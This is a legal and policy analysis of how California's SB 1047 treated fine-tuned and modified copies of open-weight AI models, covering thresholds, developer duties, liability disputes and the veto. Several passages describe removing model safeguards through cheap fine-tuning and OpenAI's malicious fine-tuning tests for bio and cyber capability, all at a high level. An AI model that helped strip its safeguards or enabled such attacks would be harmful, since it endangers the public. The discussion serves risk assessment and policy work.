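### Two modifiers in sequence

Two unconnected companies could fine-tune a covered open-weight model one after the other, each using 2 × 10^25 operations and spending $20 million, without either becoming a developer under the August amendment. The final model would have had 4 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning, a third more than the threshold.

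The definitions of the models themselves are less clear about whether different parties' fine-tuning counts together, because they don't mention who did it. A new covered model results from fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, and a derivative is a copy fine-tuned with no more than that. If a court added up two modifiers' fine-tuning and the total exceeded the threshold, the final model would be a new covered model and not a derivative. It would then have no obvious developer, because neither modifier did enough fine-tuning alone and the original developer could argue that it had trained a different model.

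A court could have avoided this only by counting each company's fine-tuning separately in all the definitions. The definition of a developer mentions derivatives, which gives some support for that reading.

If the two companies had planned to split the work, the bill would have treated them as one developer. Calvin relied on common law to stop such schemes, but the bill itself defined a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". Two companies that agreed to do 2 × 10^25 operations each would therefore have been one person that had done 4 × 10^25, at a cost of $40 million, and that person would have been the developer of a new covered model. The bill also required courts to disregard the corporate structure of affiliated companies if they had arranged it purposely and unreasonably to avoid liability and the arrangement would frustrate recovery.

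The state would still have had to prove that the companies were acting together. A contract or a shared budget would have been good evidence. It would have been much harder to prove that users of a model-sharing site were acting together when they downloaded and improved each other's work.

### A base just below 10^26

Now suppose the original developer stopped at 9 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of $90 million. The base model is not a covered model. A modifier then trains it with another 9 × 10^25 operations, for another $90 million. In total, the model has been trained with 1.8 × 10^26 operations, at a computing cost of $180 million.

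The fine-tuning rule doesn't apply, because it requires the base model to be a covered model. National Law Review left out this condition and described the rule as covering anyone who adjusted the weights of "an existing model" with enough computing, a description the modifier would easily meet. The condition appears in the enrolled bill's definitions of both a covered model and fine-tuning. An earlier version defined fine-tuning as adjusting the weights of any "trained model", according to a California State Assembly analysis, but even then only fine-tuning a covered model could create a new covered model.

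The remaining test is the one for newly trained models. The bill didn't specify whether the operations used to train the base model count toward the modified model's total. If they do, the model is well over both thresholds and is covered. But a developer had to train a model using enough computing power and at sufficient cost, and neither company did that alone. Here too the model might be covered without having a developer, unless the companies had acted in concert. If only the modifier's own operations count, the model isn't covered.

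A 12 percent increase in the base model's computing would lower the modifier's spending threshold by about 70 percent. If the original developer had used 1.01 × 10^26 operations and spent $101 million, the modifier would have become a developer after using just over 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of about $30 million. With the smaller base, it is clearly a developer only after spending more than $100 million of its own.

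The problem does not arise when one company does all the training. If the original developer took the model from 9 × 10^25 to 1.8 × 10^26 operations, it would have trained a covered model under any reading. Mowshowitz's summary of the $100 million test also expressly includes a developer's own fine-tuning costs.

Cheaper computing would have left more base models uncovered. At 40 cents per 10^18 operations, training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations costs $80 million. That model would use twice the computing of the smallest possible covered model but cost too little to be covered, so someone could retrain it with 3 × 10^25 operations, or even 10^26, without becoming a developer under the fine-tuning rule.

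### Reinforcement learning and "additional data"

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights, but it's debatable whether it does so by exposing the model to "additional data". The model generates most of the training material itself, whereas "exposing" a model to data suggests showing it examples collected beforehand.

The case for treating reinforcement learning as fine-tuning is stronger. The tasks are usually new to the model, and the training program adjusts the model's weights using its attempts and their scores, which are data that did not exist during the original training. The bill didn't require that a person write the data or gather it in advance. Engineers also commonly talk about fine-tuning a model with reinforcement learning, and a court that had to construe the bill liberally would have had little reason to prefer a narrower meaning.

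If a court had held that reinforcement learning was not fine-tuning, the result would have been odd. The bill defined a post-training modification as a change to a model's capabilities "by any means", so reinforcement learning would have been a modification unrelated to fine-tuning. A copy modified that way was a derivative, however much computing or money the modification took. A modifier could then have spent $90 million on 9 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning and left the original developer responsible for the result. Above 10^26 operations and $100 million, the modifier's run would arguably have passed the test for a newly trained model anyway, so the dispute matters mainly for runs between 3 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations.

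Even if reinforcement learning qualified as fine-tuning, modifiers would have needed to know which operations to count. Suppose adjusting the weights during a run takes 2.4 × 10^25 operations. If the developer trains on every attempt the model generates, generating them takes another 0.8 × 10^25, for a total of 3.2 × 10^25, just over the threshold. If the developer keeps only one attempt in four, generating them takes 3.2 × 10^25 and the total rises to 5.6 × 10^25. The bill referred only to fine-tuning "using a quantity of computing power". That seems broad enough to include generating the attempts, since the training can't happen without them, but a modifier could at least have argued for counting only the weight adjustments, which would have kept the run under the threshold.

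Distillation is easier to classify. A student model that starts from random weights is not a copy of its teacher, so it was not a derivative, however much it learned from the teacher's answers. If the student was a copy of a covered model, training it on those answers counted as ordinary fine-tuning. The computing power used to train the teacher did not count toward the student's total in either case.

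## What SB 1047 required of the original developer for modified copies

Under SB 1047's final text, a company that planned to train a model at a computing cost of just over $100 million and then publish its weights would have been the developer of a covered model. Its duties would have begun before training. Thousands of people might have altered the published model, but hardly any would have spent enough to become developers themselves, so the company would have kept its duties for nearly every altered copy.

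### Before training

SB 1047 required a developer to write a "safety and security protocol" before it began to train a covered model. The protocol was the developer's plan for managing the model's risks throughout its life, including the risk of enabling others to create derivatives. It had to include a testing procedure that took reasonable care to evaluate whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also had to describe in detail how the tests assessed the risks of later modifications.

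The bill let the developer choose the tests. But its definition of a modification included removing safeguards, so testing only the finished model with its safeguards in place would hardly have been enough for a company that planned to publish the weights. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), determined people could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A sensible tester would have removed the safeguards first, then given the model tools and measured how much it helped with, for example, an attack on a power grid.

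The protocol also had to address the possibility that someone would use the model to modify models or create another covered model in a way that might lead to critical harm. A model can write training data for another model or score its attempts during reinforcement learning. This was the closest SB 1047 came to a rule on distillation. Although a student model was not a derivative of its teacher, the teacher's developer had to consider whether people could use the teacher to build a dangerous student. The clause included only students that were covered models themselves, so it left out the small, cheap ones that distillation usually produces.

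The protocol could only describe planned tests because the model did not exist yet. Earlier versions of the bill required developers to specify before training which tests they would run. Calvin explains that the August amendments moved this requirement to before release, since developers often work out their tests as they go.

The developer had to follow its protocol, review it every year, publish a redacted copy and show the attorney general the full version on request. The protections in the protocol also had to be good enough to meet the duty of reasonable care, so a developer that faithfully followed a weak protocol would not have satisfied the bill, even if the document met the bill's definition of a protocol.

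### Before release

Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, the developer had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. It had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It then had to take reasonable care to implement safeguards that would prevent both the model and its derivatives from causing or materially enabling such harm.

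The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* defines reasonable care as the care a reasonable person would have taken in a similar situation. Courts already use this standard in negligence cases. It doesn't require a developer to prevent every harm, and it takes into account both the cost of precautions and the size of the risk. Until August, the bill required "reasonable assurance" instead. Brookings thought that standard was probably more rigorous, but courts had been interpreting reasonable care for hundreds of years.

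A company that publishes a model's weights has to take most of its precautions before release. It can leave dangerous material out of the training data, try to make the safeguards harder to remove, or give the model to a few trusted testers first. If none of this works well enough, it can keep the weights private.

The developer also had to take reasonable care to ensure, "to the extent reasonably possible," that people could trace the actions of derivatives, and any resulting critical harm, back to those derivatives. For an open-weight model, this might have meant building a detectable signature into the model's output. A modifier could try to remove the signature, so the qualification "reasonably possible" would have mattered a good deal.

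Finally, the developer could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. This was the bill's most important rule for dangerous open-weight models. Because others could undo a developer's precautions for a few dollars, the risk might remain unreasonable even after the developer had taken every precaution available, and it then had to withhold the weights.

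This ban did not mention what the developer knew. If a company had tested its model carefully, found nothing alarming and released it, the state could still have argued later that the risk had been unreasonable. A court would probably have judged the risk by what the company could have discovered before release, as courts usually do in negligence cases, but the drafters could have made this explicit.

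The ban also covered making a model "available", which a company does for as long as it offers the download. If the company learned a year after release that cheap fine-tuning made the model dangerous, it arguably had to take the weights down.

### Copies outside the developer's control

The bill limited several duties to copies that the developer controlled:

| Duty | Applied to copies that other people controlled? |
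|---|---|
| Protect against theft and unsafe modification | No |
| Be able to shut down the model | No |
| Report safety incidents | No |
| Test for the risks of derivatives | Yes |
| Take reasonable care over safeguards | Yes |
| Take reasonable care over attribution | Yes |
| Withhold the model if the risk is unreasonable | Yes |

The duties in the last four rows depended mainly on what the developer did before it gave the model away. To meet the duties in the first three rows, the developer would have needed continuing control over the copies.

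Opponents often overlooked the limit on shutdowns, partly because the text was unclear. In a letter to Wiener on 2 August, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that the bill required a developer to be able to shut down every covered model, even one it did not control. At the time, the words "controlled by a developer" qualified only derivatives. But an unmodified copy was also a derivative, so a downloaded copy seemed to fall under both the rule for covered models and the rule for derivatives. Wiener's August amendments resolved this by adding the same words to the rule for covered models.

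A developer had 72 hours to tell the attorney general about a safety incident affecting its model or a derivative it controlled. An incident was an event that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, such as malicious use of the weights or a critical failure of the controls that limited modification. If a stranger stripped the safeguards from a downloaded copy, the developer had no duty to report what happened to that copy. But if the developer had claimed that its safeguards were very hard to remove, and the stranger's method also worked on the original, the state could have called that an incident affecting the developer's own model.

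### Harm that did not count

SB 1047 excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably have found elsewhere. If a modified model repeated instructions from a popular chemistry textbook, the developer was not responsible for what people did with them. The August amendments narrowed the exclusion by adding the reference to an ordinary person. Calvin gives the example of a model that combines obscure virology papers into a usable plan for a biological weapon. The exclusion did not apply in that case because an ordinary person could not have produced the plan from public sources, even if an expert might have.

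The other source also could not be a covered model or a derivative of one, so a developer could not rely on this exclusion by showing that a competitor's covered model gave the same answer.

The bill also excluded harm that the developer had not caused or materially enabled by creating, storing, using or releasing the model. It didn't define "materially enabled", which Mowshowitz takes to mean a significant contribution that made a difference to the outcome. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* predicted that judges would often apply a "but-for" test, considering whether the malicious user would have caused the harm without the developer's actions.

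These readings give the same result in easy cases. For example, the developer is not responsible if the attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. The result is less clear if the attacker could have done the same damage without the model, but only after another six months of work. A strict but-for test could favor the developer, because the attack might still have happened. "Materially enabled" is naturally broader, and a court could have decided that saving an attacker six months was a material contribution.

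The but-for test might also have brought back the argument about the competitor's model, since a developer could have claimed that the attacker would otherwise have downloaded that one. If courts had accepted this, two companies that released equally dangerous models could each have escaped liability by pointing to the other, so a judge would have had good reason to resist it.

SB 1047 also excluded harm caused by a covered model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the software's ability to do that harm. For example, if someone built a hacking program and used a covered model only to translate its menus, the harm the program caused would not have counted.

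### Enforcement

Only the attorney general could sue a developer for violating these duties. The bill listed four considerations for judging whether the developer had taken reasonable care:

- the quality of its safety protocol
- how faithfully it had followed the protocol
- how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models
- how rigorously it had investigated and managed the risks

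None of these was conclusive. The comparison with developers of similarly powerful models might have been awkward for a company that published its weights, because some of those developers kept theirs private. A court could have compared the company's precautions with those of other open-weight developers or with the monitoring that a competitor could do of every customer.

The attorney general could seek a civil penalty only from 2026, and only if a violation had caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum was 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the covered model for a first violation, and 30 percent for each later one. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximums would be $10 million and $30 million. They were based on the covered model's computing cost at the time of training, so they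 would be the same even if the modifier had spent only $500.

This part of the bill allowed a penalty even if no critical harm occurred. For example, a company could face a penalty for releasing a model despite an unreasonable risk of catastrophe if the violation led to a cyberattack that did $5 million of damage.

For an actual catastrophe, damages would have mattered far more than penalties. A first penalty of $10 million is 2 percent of the bill's $500 million damage threshold. The attorney general could also have recovered monetary damages for the harm, and punitive damages under California's general rule, which requires malice, oppression or fraud. In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil objected to basing penalties on training costs, since a model's cost may be a poor measure of its danger. He also warned that full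 compensation for a catastrophe could bankrupt the developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy.

A court could also order a company to stop or change what it was doing. After the August amendments, the attorney general could seek penalties only once critical harm had happened or was imminent. The bill listed court orders separately and did not attach that condition to them, although Brookings wrote that it applied to any suit by the attorney general. Calvin notes that California law already limited such orders to wrongful acts that threatened irreparable injury. Publishing the weights of a very dangerous model would presumably qualify.

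The state would have had difficulty learning of a model's risks in time. The attorney general would have had the company's protocol since before training, but the company would have had until 30 days after the model's first use or release to submit its risk assessment. If the company published the weights on the first day, they might already have been on thousands of computers when the state received the assessment. The bill would have protected employees who warned the state earlier.

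SB 1047 would have voided contract terms that waived liability for a violation or shifted it to someone else in exchange for access to the developer's products. This would have been a real change for software companies, whose contracts with users often prevent negligence claims over purely economic losses, as Andreessen Horowitz pointed out. A developer could still have used its license to forbid people to remove a model's safeguards, and a court might have given it some credit for that, but it could not have made everyone who downloaded the model agree to cover its liability under the bill.

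### A stranger's $500 fine-tune

Suppose a stranger downloads the company's model and spends $500 fine-tuning it until it no longer refuses any request. The altered model gives the stranger precise instructions for attacking a power grid, and the attack causes $600 million in damage. The stranger has committed serious crimes but is not a developer under the bill. The attorney general sues the company for a penalty and damages.

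The state first has to show that the company developed a covered model and that the attack was a critical harm. The amount of damage, the target and the precise instructions all fit the definition. The company might argue that any ordinary person could have found the instructions in public sources, and if that is true, the state's case fails.

The company could also have argued that a $500 fine-tune was not a derivative under the faulty definition. Even if the court read that definition literally, the state could reasonably have replied that the stranger began with an unmodified copy, which was certainly a derivative, and that this copy materially enabled the attack by giving the stranger something to fine-tune.

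To prove causation, the state would probably call experts to testify that the stranger could not have planned the attack without the model. The company might present evidence that a smaller model, well below the bill's thresholds, gives equally good instructions after the same fine-tuning. It might also show that the stranger was a skilled engineer who had trained the model on private notes, so the dangerous knowledge came from the stranger.

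If the state proves causation, it still has to prove a violation. The company would very likely lose if its own tests had shown that $500 of fine-tuning made the model competent at attacking power grids, and it published the weights anyway. But suppose the company had brought in outside experts, tested the model on this kind of attack with its safeguards removed, and found it useless, and then months after the release someone discovered a new fine-tuning method that brought out the ability. The company would have a strong defense, because it had looked for the danger sensibly and had no good reason to expect it.

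The state also has to show that the violation caused the damage. Suppose the company never tested a version without safeguards, but the best tests available at the time would have found nothing. The company violated its testing duties, but the attack would have happened even if it had complied, so the state would have trouble obtaining a penalty or damages for that violation.

SB 1047 required the original developer to take care over safeguards for derivatives of its model, regardless of who controlled them. The developer could not escape this duty simply by proving that it had never met the person who altered a copy and had no control over that copy.

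### Why this was not strict liability

A common complaint was that SB 1047 made developers liable for whatever others did with their models. The magazine Reason wrote that it would hold them liable for "harmful modifications and misuse by bad actors". LexisNexis' *Controversial California AI safety bill* reported similar fears among open-source developers who could not control how people used their technology. Neither mentioned strict liability, but a reader could easily have concluded that the original developer would be liable for any harmful modification.

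Under strict liability, a person pays for the harm an activity causes, however careful they were. American courts apply it to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting. If the company in the scenario had done the thorough tests, it would still have to pay under strict liability but would probably win under SB 1047. Mowshowitz makes the same point about fine-tuning. If someone modified a model and did harm with it, the developer was liable only if its own failure to take reasonable care caused or materially enabled the harm.

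The best evidence against the strict-liability reading is that Weil, who wanted strict liability, criticized the May version of the bill for holding developers liable only if they had failed to take the required precautions. Weil expected the state to have great difficulty proving such a failure if nobody had yet thought of a better precaution. The August change from reasonable assurance to reasonable care moved the bill even further from strict liability.

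The complaint was partly right. The original developer was responsible for foreseeable modifications by third parties, and for a sufficiently dangerous model the only reasonable precaution might have been not to publish the weights. Mowshowitz accepted this consequence, arguing that a company in that position had a safety problem to solve before it released anything.

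## The dispute over holding original developers responsible

Much of the argument over SB 1047 concerned companies like Meta, which publishes the weights of its Llama models. Meta told the Los Angeles Times in August 2024 that people had downloaded Llama 3 about 20 million times since April. The bill would not have covered those copies, but it might have covered a future Llama model. Meta would then have had duties covering what millions of other people did to that model.

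The two sides were often arguing about different versions of the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce wrote in May about the April version, Meta wrote in June, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote on 2 August, two weeks before the last major amendments. Some of their complaints were accurate at the time but out of date within weeks. Their main objection, that a developer shouldn't be held responsible for other people's modifications, applied to every version.

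### Foreseeing and stopping what strangers do

The Chamber and nine other business groups made this objection in a letter of 8 May, published by SIIA (2024), a software trade association that signed it. They argued that the bill exposed developers to liability "for failing to foresee and block any harmful use of their models by others". They pointed to the clause, later deleted, that counted a capability as hazardous even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model. In their view, this made developers responsible for harms that the model would never cause as released. They also complained that reporting safety incidents would require monitoring every downstream use, which is impossible with open weights.

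Meta made a similar case in a letter by Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer for policy. According to *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024), a political newsletter, Sherman wrote that the bill would effectively make developers liable for scenarios they weren't equipped to prevent. He also complained that there were "no existing benchmarks" for the safety tests the bill called for, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. This was a serious objection, because a duty to test for danger is hard to apply when nobody agrees on how to test, and a developer could find out only in court that its tests had been too weak.

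Senator Wiener answered the objection about testing in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024), writing that many developers of the largest models were already testing for catastrophic capabilities and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was working on standards. *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply to critics in Congress, adds that NIST released detailed guidance in July 2024 and that the bill would not have required developers to follow it.

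Wiener also stressed that developers had to mitigate the risk of catastrophe, not eliminate it. He told them that if they tested a model and found no sign of extreme hazards, they were "in the clear". That assurance went a little further than the bill's text, because the ban on unreasonably dangerous releases didn't mention what the developer knew. But his account was closer to the bill than the Chamber's suggestion that a developer had to foresee everything.

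Nobody seriously disputed that a company can't stop a stranger from altering a downloaded copy of its model. The Chamber and Meta argued that it was therefore unfair to hold the company responsible for what happened to that copy. Zvi Mowshowitz argued that if anyone can cheaply remove an open model's safeguards, a law that removable safeguards can satisfy protects nobody, so the developer has to consider altered copies before it publishes the model. The supporters seem to have had the stronger argument, because the company knowingly chooses to give up control. It is harder to say whether the company can predict the consequences, but researchers have since been able to test this.

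### Whether the wrongdoer alone should answer

The Chamber proposed that liability "should rest with the user who intended to do harm". Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that federal law already made it a crime to build biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks, and argued that the state should penalize bad conduct instead of regulating a technology. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who campaigned against the bill, similarly argued in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* that legislators should regulate applications of AI. He would have welcomed a ban on nonconsensual deepfake pornography, for example, and more investment in safety research.

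These proposals would work if the wrongdoer could be deterred, caught and made to pay. Someone who uses a modified model to cause $600 million in damage almost certainly can't pay for it, and may be anonymous or in another country. *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* starts from this problem. It argues that somebody will bear the cost of a disaster, and that as far as possible this should be "the actors best placed to prevent the harm" rather than the victims. It agrees that anyone who deploys AI in a dangerous setting should also bear responsibility, and notes that SB 1047 would not have prevented them from being held responsible.

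Mozilla (2024), writing with the AI organizations EleutherAI and Hugging Face, similarly asked legislators to allocate responsibility according to the ability of developers and deployers "to either cause or mitigate harms". Critics and supporters could therefore agree on this principle and still disagree about the bill, because they had different views of who could prevent which harms.

Who should be held responsible probably depends on the modifier. A hospital that carelessly fine-tunes a model on bad clinical data is much better placed than the original developer to prevent the harm, since it knows the data and the patients. But a terrorist who fine-tunes a model to help with a weapon won't prevent the harm, so the original developer is the last careful party. SB 1047 dealt only with catastrophes, where deliberate misuse matters more. The Chamber still had a point when it complained that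 the bill focused almost entirely on developers and ignored everyone else in the supply chain, since careless modifiers below the fine-tuning threshold had no duties under it.

Supporters also relied on the idea that the original developer had done most of the work. That is true of the computing, but it's less clear that the developer also contributes most of the danger. A modifier's private notes, for example, could supply the one piece of knowledge that makes an attack possible. The bill partly met this objection by requiring that the developer's model had at least "materially enabled" the harm. Calvin presented this requirement as a clarification that the bill did not override the ordinary rule of tort law. But a base model and a modifier's notes could both be material contributions, so the developer could still be liable for a combination it had no way to test.

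### Two opposite complaints about modifiers

Andreessen Horowitz complained about derivatives mainly on behalf of those who modify models. It noticed that the definition of a covered model derivative set no minimum for computing or spending, and concluded that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. This would have alarmed a firm that invests in startups, many of them built on open models.

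The definition did lack a minimum, but the firm's conclusion was wrong because the duties for a derivative fell on the original developer. The firm also wrote that at least three existing models, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and probably GPT-4, already exceeded the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. It was counting the operations used to train those models from scratch, while the threshold applied to operations used to fine-tune a covered model.

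The firm was right that the bill had no cost test for fine-tuning, and Wiener added one two weeks later. The firm also warned that startups could suddenly lose a model they depended on if a court ordered its developer to shut it down. This was a real risk for startups using a hosted model, but those that had downloaded the weights would have kept their copies.

The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, had the opposite worry. In a statement that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted, it objected that the bill gave derivatives special treatment. A startup that built on a big company's model escaped the duties, while one that trained its own covered model had to meet all of them. The group predicted that this would reduce the number of independent models and strengthen the largest companies. It read the bill more accurately than Andreessen Horowitz did,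 but the effect it predicted would have been small, because only a startup prepared to spend more than $100 million on computing faced that choice.

### What ordinary law already required

Wiener's main response on liability was that developers could already be held liable. California's Civil Code requires everyone to take reasonable care not to cause death, injury or property damage, and he argued that this duty applies to developers of AI models of any size. In 2024, anyone harmed by a model could sue its developer and try to prove the case. Wiener had rejected three harsher ideas: automatic liability for damage, a state license for releasing a model, and a right for members of the public to sue under the bill.

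He went further in July, after Andreessen Horowitz and the startup investor Y Combinator had warned founders about new liability. In his *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), he called the bill's liability "profoundly smaller and more narrow than existing law". Only the attorney general could sue, and only over models that cost more than $100 million to train.

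Andreessen Horowitz replied that contracts already limited software developers' liability for purely economic losses, and that SB 1047 would add new obligations such as outside audits. The firm also observed that American law normally regulates technology when companies deploy it to consumers. Even the strict rules on defective products apply only once a company sells or distributes a product.

The argument about contracts has little force in a catastrophe, because people killed in an attack on a power grid have signed no contract with the company that trained the model, and their deaths are not purely economic losses.

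But Wiener's comparison was misleading too. The Assembly committee's summary describes the bill's duties as "cumulative" with existing ones, so the attorney general's narrower claim would have added to the broader claims others could already bring. Wiener also wrote that the state could sue only after a catastrophe, but the text at the time allowed it to act on an imminent threat. And a developer could break the bill's rules on protocols and testing without doing anything ordinarily considered negligent.

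Ordinary law was least certain about the situation that the opponents complained about. Courts are often reluctant to hold one party responsible for another's deliberate crime, especially if the criminal has changed the product first, though they sometimes do so if the crime was foreseeable. Wiener described the law on AI developers' liability as "new and unsettled". SB 1047 would have settled part of it by stating that the original developer had to take care over derivatives. He could fairly call that a clarification, but it would have removed the developers' best defense.

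### Whether companies would have stopped publishing weights

Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, argued in a letter of 7 August, which the House Science Committee Democrats published, that if the law held original developers liable for downstream misuse, bigger companies would naturally respond by no longer giving away the advanced models that smaller companies use. Opponents told Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* that they feared Meta in particular would do this, leaving startups that couldn't afford to train their own models without models to work with.

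The argument doesn't require the bill to ban anything. A company that publishes weights may earn little from it directly, so even a modest legal risk could outweigh the benefit. Wiener's reply to Meta that the bill "doesn't ban open sourcing" therefore missed part of the objection. His stronger reply was that almost all open-source developers would have had no duties, because the bill applied only to models more powerful than any that existed. He also thought the next generation of models probably wouldn't have the dangerous capabilities, and that frontier models might never have them. Developers of models without those capabilities would have had little to do beyond testing.

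Some opponents overstated the duties. In a letter published by the International Center for Law & Economics (2024), a coalition claimed that developers would have to "guarantee" that nobody could misuse their models. But the version of the bill that the Assembly committee examined in June stated that reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty. The AI Alliance, a group that IBM and Meta launched, argued in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* that nobody could comply with a duty to shut down copies that other people had downloaded. Wiener replied that he had never intended such a duty, and amendments removed the doubt.

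Wiener had cited an advisory committee and a seat on the regulator's board as ways the bill supported open-source development. Andreessen Horowitz replied that these gave open models no legal protection, and that the committee's guidelines might even hurt them. Courts often look at official guidance to decide what is reasonable, so the guidelines could be used against a developer that departed from them. The firm's reading was fair, because neither provision exempted open developers from the regulator's decisions.

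The academics who supported the bill were more open than Wiener about its intended effect. They expected liability to discourage developers from releasing open weights "in cases where the risks are real and unreasonable", much as scientists in other fields sometimes decide that their research is too dangerous. The main disagreement was over how many safe models companies would also hold back for fear of liability, which nobody could measure because the bill never took effect. Companies had an obvious interest in predicting a high number, but it would be surprising if the number were zero.

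The amendments to SB 1047 persuaded few of its opponents. In June, the California Chamber of Commerce acknowledged that amendments included "important steps" to respond to the open-source community, but it still opposed the bill. Meta declined to discuss the August amendments with the Los Angeles Times. The week before, its representative had called SB 1047 "a really hard bill to red line and fix."

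### The committee's 200,000 tokens

One of the opponents' best arguments came from the Assembly privacy committee, which supported the bill. The committee compared the amount of data used to train a model with the amount of fine-tuning data that starts to change its behavior. According to leaked specifications, which the committee warned might not be entirely reliable, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens. According to OpenAI's guidance for customers, a model's behavior begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples. If each example has about 2,048 tokens, 100 examples contain roughly 200,000 tokens.

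200,000 / 13,000,000,000,000 ≈ 1.5 × 10^-8

That is one token of fine-tuning for every 65 million tokens of original training. Because of this gap, the committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety up to the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations.

The gap looks just as large when measured in operations. For a covered model with 556 billion parameters, one pass through 200,000 tokens takes 6 × (5.56 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^5), or about 6.7 × 10^17 operations, which costs 67 cents at $1 per 10^18 operations. The modifier could use about 45 million times as much computing before taking over responsibility for the model.

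A hundred examples can change a model's tone, or perhaps stop it from refusing requests, but they can't teach it virology, so these figures don't show that a safe model can be made dangerous for 67 cents. The committee's comparison combined two problems that need different answers. Removing a safeguard is cheap if the model already has the dangerous ability, but adding an ability can take a great deal of data and computing. A modifier who used 2 × 10^25 operations might add abilities that the original developer could not have anticipated.

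The first problem supports holding the original developer responsible, and the second supports the opponents. No single threshold deals well with both. If the legislature had lowered the threshold to match the 200,000 tokens, a hobbyist using a dollar's worth of computing would have had to write a safety protocol, and the company that trained the model would not have been responsible just when its safeguards failed. A threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations avoided those results but left the company nominally responsible for some very large modifications.

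SB 1047's duty of reasonable care was less strict than the committee's word "guaranteeing" suggests, but in 2024 few people could say what careful testing for modifications would involve for a leading model.

### Testing the worst version before release

Before OpenAI published the weights of its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, for example, its researchers tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They worked on biology and cybersecurity separately. For biology, they gave the model a web browser and used reinforcement learning to train it on tasks related to creating biological threats. For cybersecurity, they trained it to write and run code in capture-the-flag challenges, which involve breaking into deliberately vulnerable systems.

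They then compared the altered models with others. The altered gpt-oss performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below "High" capability in both fields. High is the level at which OpenAI's internal safety policy calls for stronger safeguards. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might have increased biological capabilities slightly but did not substantially advance them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near the same level. OpenAI's internal safety advisers reviewed the work and agreed that even fine-tuning with the company's own advanced training methods had not brought the larger model to High. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss, though it did not release the altered versions.

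This weakens the claim that a developer can't foresee what strangers will do to its model. OpenAI only needed to find out how dangerous a capable and well-funded modifier could make the model, which it could do in advance without predicting each modification. The model card states that a rigorous assessment should test "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model". SB 1047 would have required very similar testing. OpenAI released the weights afterward, so a developer can do worst-case testing and still release a model openly.

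This was an easy case, though, because the result was reassuring. It doesn't show whether a company would withhold a model it had already announced if the altered version did reach High. OpenAI also tested its own product, and its researchers could try only the methods they knew in 2025. Someone may find better ones, and nobody can recall the weights once they are released. The result covers only these models and two fields, so it may not hold for stronger open models.

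Comparing a model with other open models also provides weaker evidence than comparing it with a fixed level of danger. If each developer checks only that its model is not much more dangerous than the last one released, small increases in danger could add up to a large one that no single developer caused. SB 1047's rule on information from competing covered models would have limited developers' use of this comparison as a defense.

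Worst-case testing measures what a model can do after its safeguards fail, while other research tries to make safeguards harder to remove. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) proposes filtering dangerous material out of the pre-training data so that open-weight models resist tampering from the start. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but the model still has the dangerous knowledge, and a little fine-tuning can bring it out. If the model never learned the material, a modifier has to find it and teach it to the model, which should take more data, computing and expertise.

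Filtering can't make a model safe against everyone. A modifier who has the filtered-out documents can train the model on them. A model that can search the web may also be able to look up the missing information, which is presumably one reason OpenAI's researchers gave their model a browser. Filtering also seems better suited to biology than to hacking, because text about dangerous biology is fairly distinct from other text, while attackers use much the same programming skills as other programmers.

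Mowshowitz's premise that precautions on open models are trivial to undo described trained refusals well, but it may not hold for every safeguard. Under SB 1047, a court could have expected developers to use better precautions as they became available. A company that had filtered its training data and tested the most dangerous version of its model it could make would have been in a much stronger position than one that had only trained its model to refuse harmful requests.

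### Derivatives and the veto

The veto message from Newsom (2024) to the state senate doesn't mention derivatives, fine-tuning, open-source models or the liability of original developers.

He first objected to the bill's thresholds. He wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous or more so. He also complained that the bill ignored whether people deployed a model in a high-risk setting, relied on it for critical decisions or gave it sensitive data, yet applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. Finally, he wanted regulation based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

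Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state had to act before a major catastrophe, and wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did nothing.

Some of Newsom's objections bear indirectly on modified models. Many small, specialized models are fine-tuned versions of larger ones. SB 1047 covered these only if the base was a covered model, so his first objection would, if anything, support regulating more modified models. His second objection was closer to Ng's view that the law should regulate applications, and would shift attention toward whoever deploys a model, often the same party that modified it. He also wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable", but he didn't say whether a developer that carelessly published a dangerous model would count as a bad actor.

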